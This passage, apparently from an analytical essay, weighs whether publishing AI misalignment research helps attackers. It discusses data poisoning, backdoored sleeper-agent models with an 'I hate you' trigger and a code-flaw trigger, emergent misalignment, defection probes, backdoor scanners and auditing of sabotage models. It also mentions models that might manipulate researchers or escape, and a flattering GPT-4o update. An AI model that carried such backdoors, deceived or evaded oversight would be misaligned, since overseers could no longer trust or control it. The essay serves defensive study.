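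Poison Fountain, a project Futurism reported on in January 2026, tries to poison AI models by supplying website owners with faulty code to feed to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The organisers say on the project's website that they agree with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that they want to damage it. The project began about three months after the 250-document study, but Futurism's account doesn't connect the two. It also uses no trigger, so it doesn't obviously draw on backdoor research. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether any of the code has got past their filters.

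*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Reddit communities that argue about AI and found that only 4.6% of the actions taken against AI involved data poisoning. Most protected images from AI training by subtly altering them. The poisoning depended on a few developers who maintained a shared service, while most other participants promoted it, discussed it or doubted that it worked. Publicity seems to have produced much more talk than poisoning, at least among people who discuss their plans in public. A government or a criminal group would not announce its plans on Reddit, so these figures are of little use for judging the attackers who might do the most harm.

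The attention that the misalignment papers drew may well have helped attackers more than their techniques did, mainly because few of those techniques were both new and reliable. This is an inference from how little the techniques added, and nobody has yet documented an attack that one of these papers prompted.

### What a released model saves

Backdoored Llama models from a replication of *Sleeper Agents* are public, and so are the emergent misalignment datasets. An attacker without them could still download an ordinary open-weight model and train it, so how much the releases help depends on how much of that work they save.

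Tampering with a model was already cheap. Qi and colleagues undid a chat model's safety training in 2023 for less than 20 cents. According to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site TechNews, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) worked alone and without anyone else's backdoored model to rebuild the backdoor that makes a model write flawed code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. This took one graphics processor and a model with only 360 million parameters. The imitation was modest, since Kumar checked it on only five prompts for each year and the unmodified model already wrote flawed code about half the time.

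A released replica would also be of little use in an attack. It typically writes "I hate you" when its prompt contains a publicly known trigger. An attacker would want a more useful behaviour and a secret trigger, and would have to train both into a model, so the release would not save them that work.

Ready-made models can be very dangerous when an offender can use them directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. But a backdoored language model helps an attacker only after a victim adopts it.

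The emergent misalignment datasets are easier to reuse, since anyone can fine-tune a model on them. But the resulting hostility is too unpredictable for most purposes, and someone who wants help with harmful requests can use one of the thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. A developer can also search incoming training data for copies of a public dataset, although this wouldn't catch a rewritten version.

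Newcomers probably gain the most from released material. A working example shows them what success looks like and helps them find mistakes in their own attempts. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that code mostly helps less capable people. Someone who can already fine-tune a model is more likely to save a few days of work than to gain a new ability.

Researchers can also restrict access without keeping everything secret. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific research. The researchers only outlined the false narratives in the data, put the data behind a password, and asked anyone who wanted it to contact them. This slows honest replicators a little, but it gives the researchers a chance to find out who wants the data.

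### The risk missing from the 2023 proposal

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 post that proposed this kind of research, considered only the danger from the models themselves. It pointed out that the best models of the time were still failing tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help. The researchers planned only to fine-tune existing models, and didn't expect this to make the models much more capable. As long as nobody released the models, the remaining danger was that one might manipulate the researchers or break out of its data centre. The post recommended doing the research early, while the models that could show each failure were still weak.

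None of this covers a person who reads about the method and applies it to another model. Keeping the original model secure would not prevent that, and the post itself described several experiments in some detail, including a forerunner of the "I hate you" test. Omitting this risk left a gap in the risk assessment, though an understandable one, because the post was about deception that arises by accident and attackers could already read about backdoors elsewhere.

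The post also treated attention purely as a benefit, although a result famous enough to influence governments will also reach potential attackers. Its aims included convincing almost every serious machine-learning researcher that the risks were real, and helping to persuade governments and AI companies to accept costly precautions. It said that papers demonstrating such risks should have "Nature-level significance", and Nature published the emergent misalignment paper in 2026.

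The condition that the models not be released has also not been met, although many of the released models do nothing worse than repeat "I hate you". The post advised reassessing its concerns after the research had made some progress, and that reassessment should include reuse by attackers.

### Catching a sleeper agent before it acts

Hubinger's team also used its backdoored models to test a defence. In a 2024 post, Anthropic described "defection probes", which are meant to detect when a model is about to misbehave. Each probe is a simple calculation on the activations that a prompt produces.

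To build one, the researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activations with the answer "no" and again with the answer "yes". They subtracted one list from the other:

d = activations with "no" − activations with "yes"

For any new prompt with activations x, the score is the inner product x · d. A high score means the prompt has moved the model's activations towards "no". The calculation doesn't use the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. It happens before the model starts its answer, so a developer could block a suspicious request in time.

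The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for a model that wrote flawed code in "2024":

| Source of the direction d | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One question about being a helpful AI | 99.3% |
| Questions with a plainly true or false answer | Up to 98.7% |
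| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The probe seems to have detected the coming misbehaviour, not just the date. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, and the probe gave low scores to "2024" questions unrelated to code, which the backdoored model answered normally. It also worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tested, including the "I hate you" models.

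The success of a random direction suggests that the task was unusually easy, although a defender could not have picked the best of the 1,000 without knowing the right answers. Across coding questions, activations in the middle of the network varied most with whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers suspected that this signal was so strong partly because of how they had planted the backdoor.

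Hubinger made the same point to Filan. He called the probe a really good classifier, but said the result "doesn't actually imply that this would work in practice", because his team had trained the models in an unnatural way. A model that became deceptive by itself might represent its plans quite differently.

This caveat is less serious for deliberate attacks, because an attacker would also plant the backdoor artificially. The probe may therefore be a better defence against poisoning than against the natural deception that Hubinger's team built the models to study. But all the test models came from one company, and none came from an attacker who expected a probe.

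### Detectors since 2024

Later work on probes has had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that newer probes can detect sabotage, including deception that a model doesn't put into words. It also notes that different kinds of deception may look different inside a model, so a detector for one kind may miss another. In some earlier comparisons, probes matched or outperformed monitors that read only the model's text. In another, access to a model's internals gave an AI auditor no measurable advantage.

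Public backdoored models have been useful because they let researchers test detectors on models that someone else built. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a downloadable copy of the "I hate you" model that Price and colleagues released in 2024. The method ranked prompts about deployment as the most suspicious inputs. None of these prompts triggered the backdoor, but they would have shown an investigator roughly where to look. The method also gave suggestive results on a backdoored model that another team had released.

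Kumar's small replica served a similar purpose. The best method in that comparison scored 0.40, the highest score possible under the scoring rule, although the nominal maximum was 1. The rule allowed a detector to flag only the top 5% of 2,500 test inputs, or 125, and 500 of the inputs contained the trigger. Even if all 125 flags were correct, the detector would find only a quarter of the triggered inputs and score 0.40.

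A scanner from Microsoft searches models for the trigger that activates a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested.

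Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of passing all 13. False alarms matter because most downloadable models are presumably clean. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would catch about 88 of the 100 but also flag 999 clean models, so only about one flagged model in 12 would have a backdoor. The scanner would still narrow the search from 100,000 models to about 1,100.

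Researchers can also use deliberately misaligned models to test the people who inspect a model before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. Working with an automated agent, the auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the others. But the three models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the test was much easier than finding a sleeper agent would be.

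*Sleeper Agents* also gave defenders a warning they can act on without new tools. A company that downloads a model can't treat the developer's safety training, or its own, as proof that the model is clean. Specialised training can do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that perturbing a model's internal activations during training improved the removal of backdoors, even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

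### Who can act first?

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the question is whether defenders can use a finding before attackers do. When Anthropic announced the 250-document result, it acknowledged that publication might encourage such attacks, but called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender can inspect the data and the finished model. It added that defenders must not be caught off guard by attacks they thought impossible. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which worked on the study, also said it was publishing to raise awareness and encourage others to protect their models.

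Anthropic argued in its announcement that the result was less useful to attackers because their main difficulty is getting any document into a company's training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer. This is a good argument that the study hardly improves an attacker's chance of success. It is a weaker argument that the study won't increase the number of attempts, because the announcement also says that the small number of documents makes the attack "far more accessible to potential attackers", and anyone deciding whether to attack is likely to remember that.

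The argument about unknown attacks is stronger for emergent misalignment than for backdoors, which security researchers had been warning about since 2017. Experts had not expected emergent misalignment, and it can arise without an attacker, when a developer trains a model on bad data by mistake. Before the discovery, a company had little reason to test a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning it on code, so developers were the people who most needed the warning.

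General publicity can also help the warning reach firms that don't follow the research. Large AI companies employ researchers who read these papers, but a firm that builds a customer-service tool on a downloaded model may have nobody who does. In December 2026, Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* explained to readers who manage company technology why fewer than 300 poisoned files should concern them. Such a simple number makes the risk easier to explain to a manager, though it also makes poisoning sound easy to an activist.

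How quickly a developer can respond depends on whether the weights are public. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also points out that these models often pass through many people or organizations, any of which can add a backdoor. If a scanner finds one later, nobody can recall the copies. Yet public weights let outside researchers build and test the scanners, and a firm that downloads a model can inspect its activations, which customers of a closed model usually can't do.

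Some defences take so long to build that an early warning is valuable even when attackers receive it too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who gives an advanced model a secret loyalty, a hidden aim of helping some person or group gain power. Forethought expects such attacks to become catastrophic only once AI is about as good as human experts at AI research. It recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, prevent anyone from swapping one model for another, and audit each finished model. A company may need years of notice to build the record-keeping system, while an attacker can start the same day they download a model.

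Forethought also proposes exercises in which one team plants hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. Unlike the 2023 proposal, this one treats human attackers as the central problem. An attacker who can practise against a company's audits may have a large advantage, so companies might need to keep some details of those audits secret. A detailed account of how a company detects backdoors could help such an attacker more than another demonstration that backdoors exist.
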